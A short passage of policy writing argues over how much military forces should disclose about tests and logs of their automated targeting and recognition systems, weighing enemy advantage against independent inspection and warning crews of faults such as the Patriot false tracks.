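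Armed forces have a serious objection to disclosing such details, because they could help an enemy. If a published test showed that software could not recognise trucks under a certain kind of netting, an enemy would use that netting to hide its trucks. If an enemy knew that a crew could check only four missile tracks a minute, it would fire missiles faster than that. Detailed logs could also expose informants or reveal how a force intercepts calls.

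The objection is much weaker for yearly totals than for such details. Publishing the share of planted errors that reviewers caught would not tell an enemy which ones the reviewers missed. A legislature could let inspectors with security clearance see the full tests and logs and publish their conclusions after a delay. Allies could receive more of the detail under existing agreements on secret information. The inspectors would need the power to choose their own cases, because a ministry that chose them could make almost any system look safe.

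Secrecy also harms the forces that rely on it. If a force classifies a fault so tightly that its own crews never hear of it, they will be as unprepared as the Patriot crews whom nobody had warned about false missile tracks.
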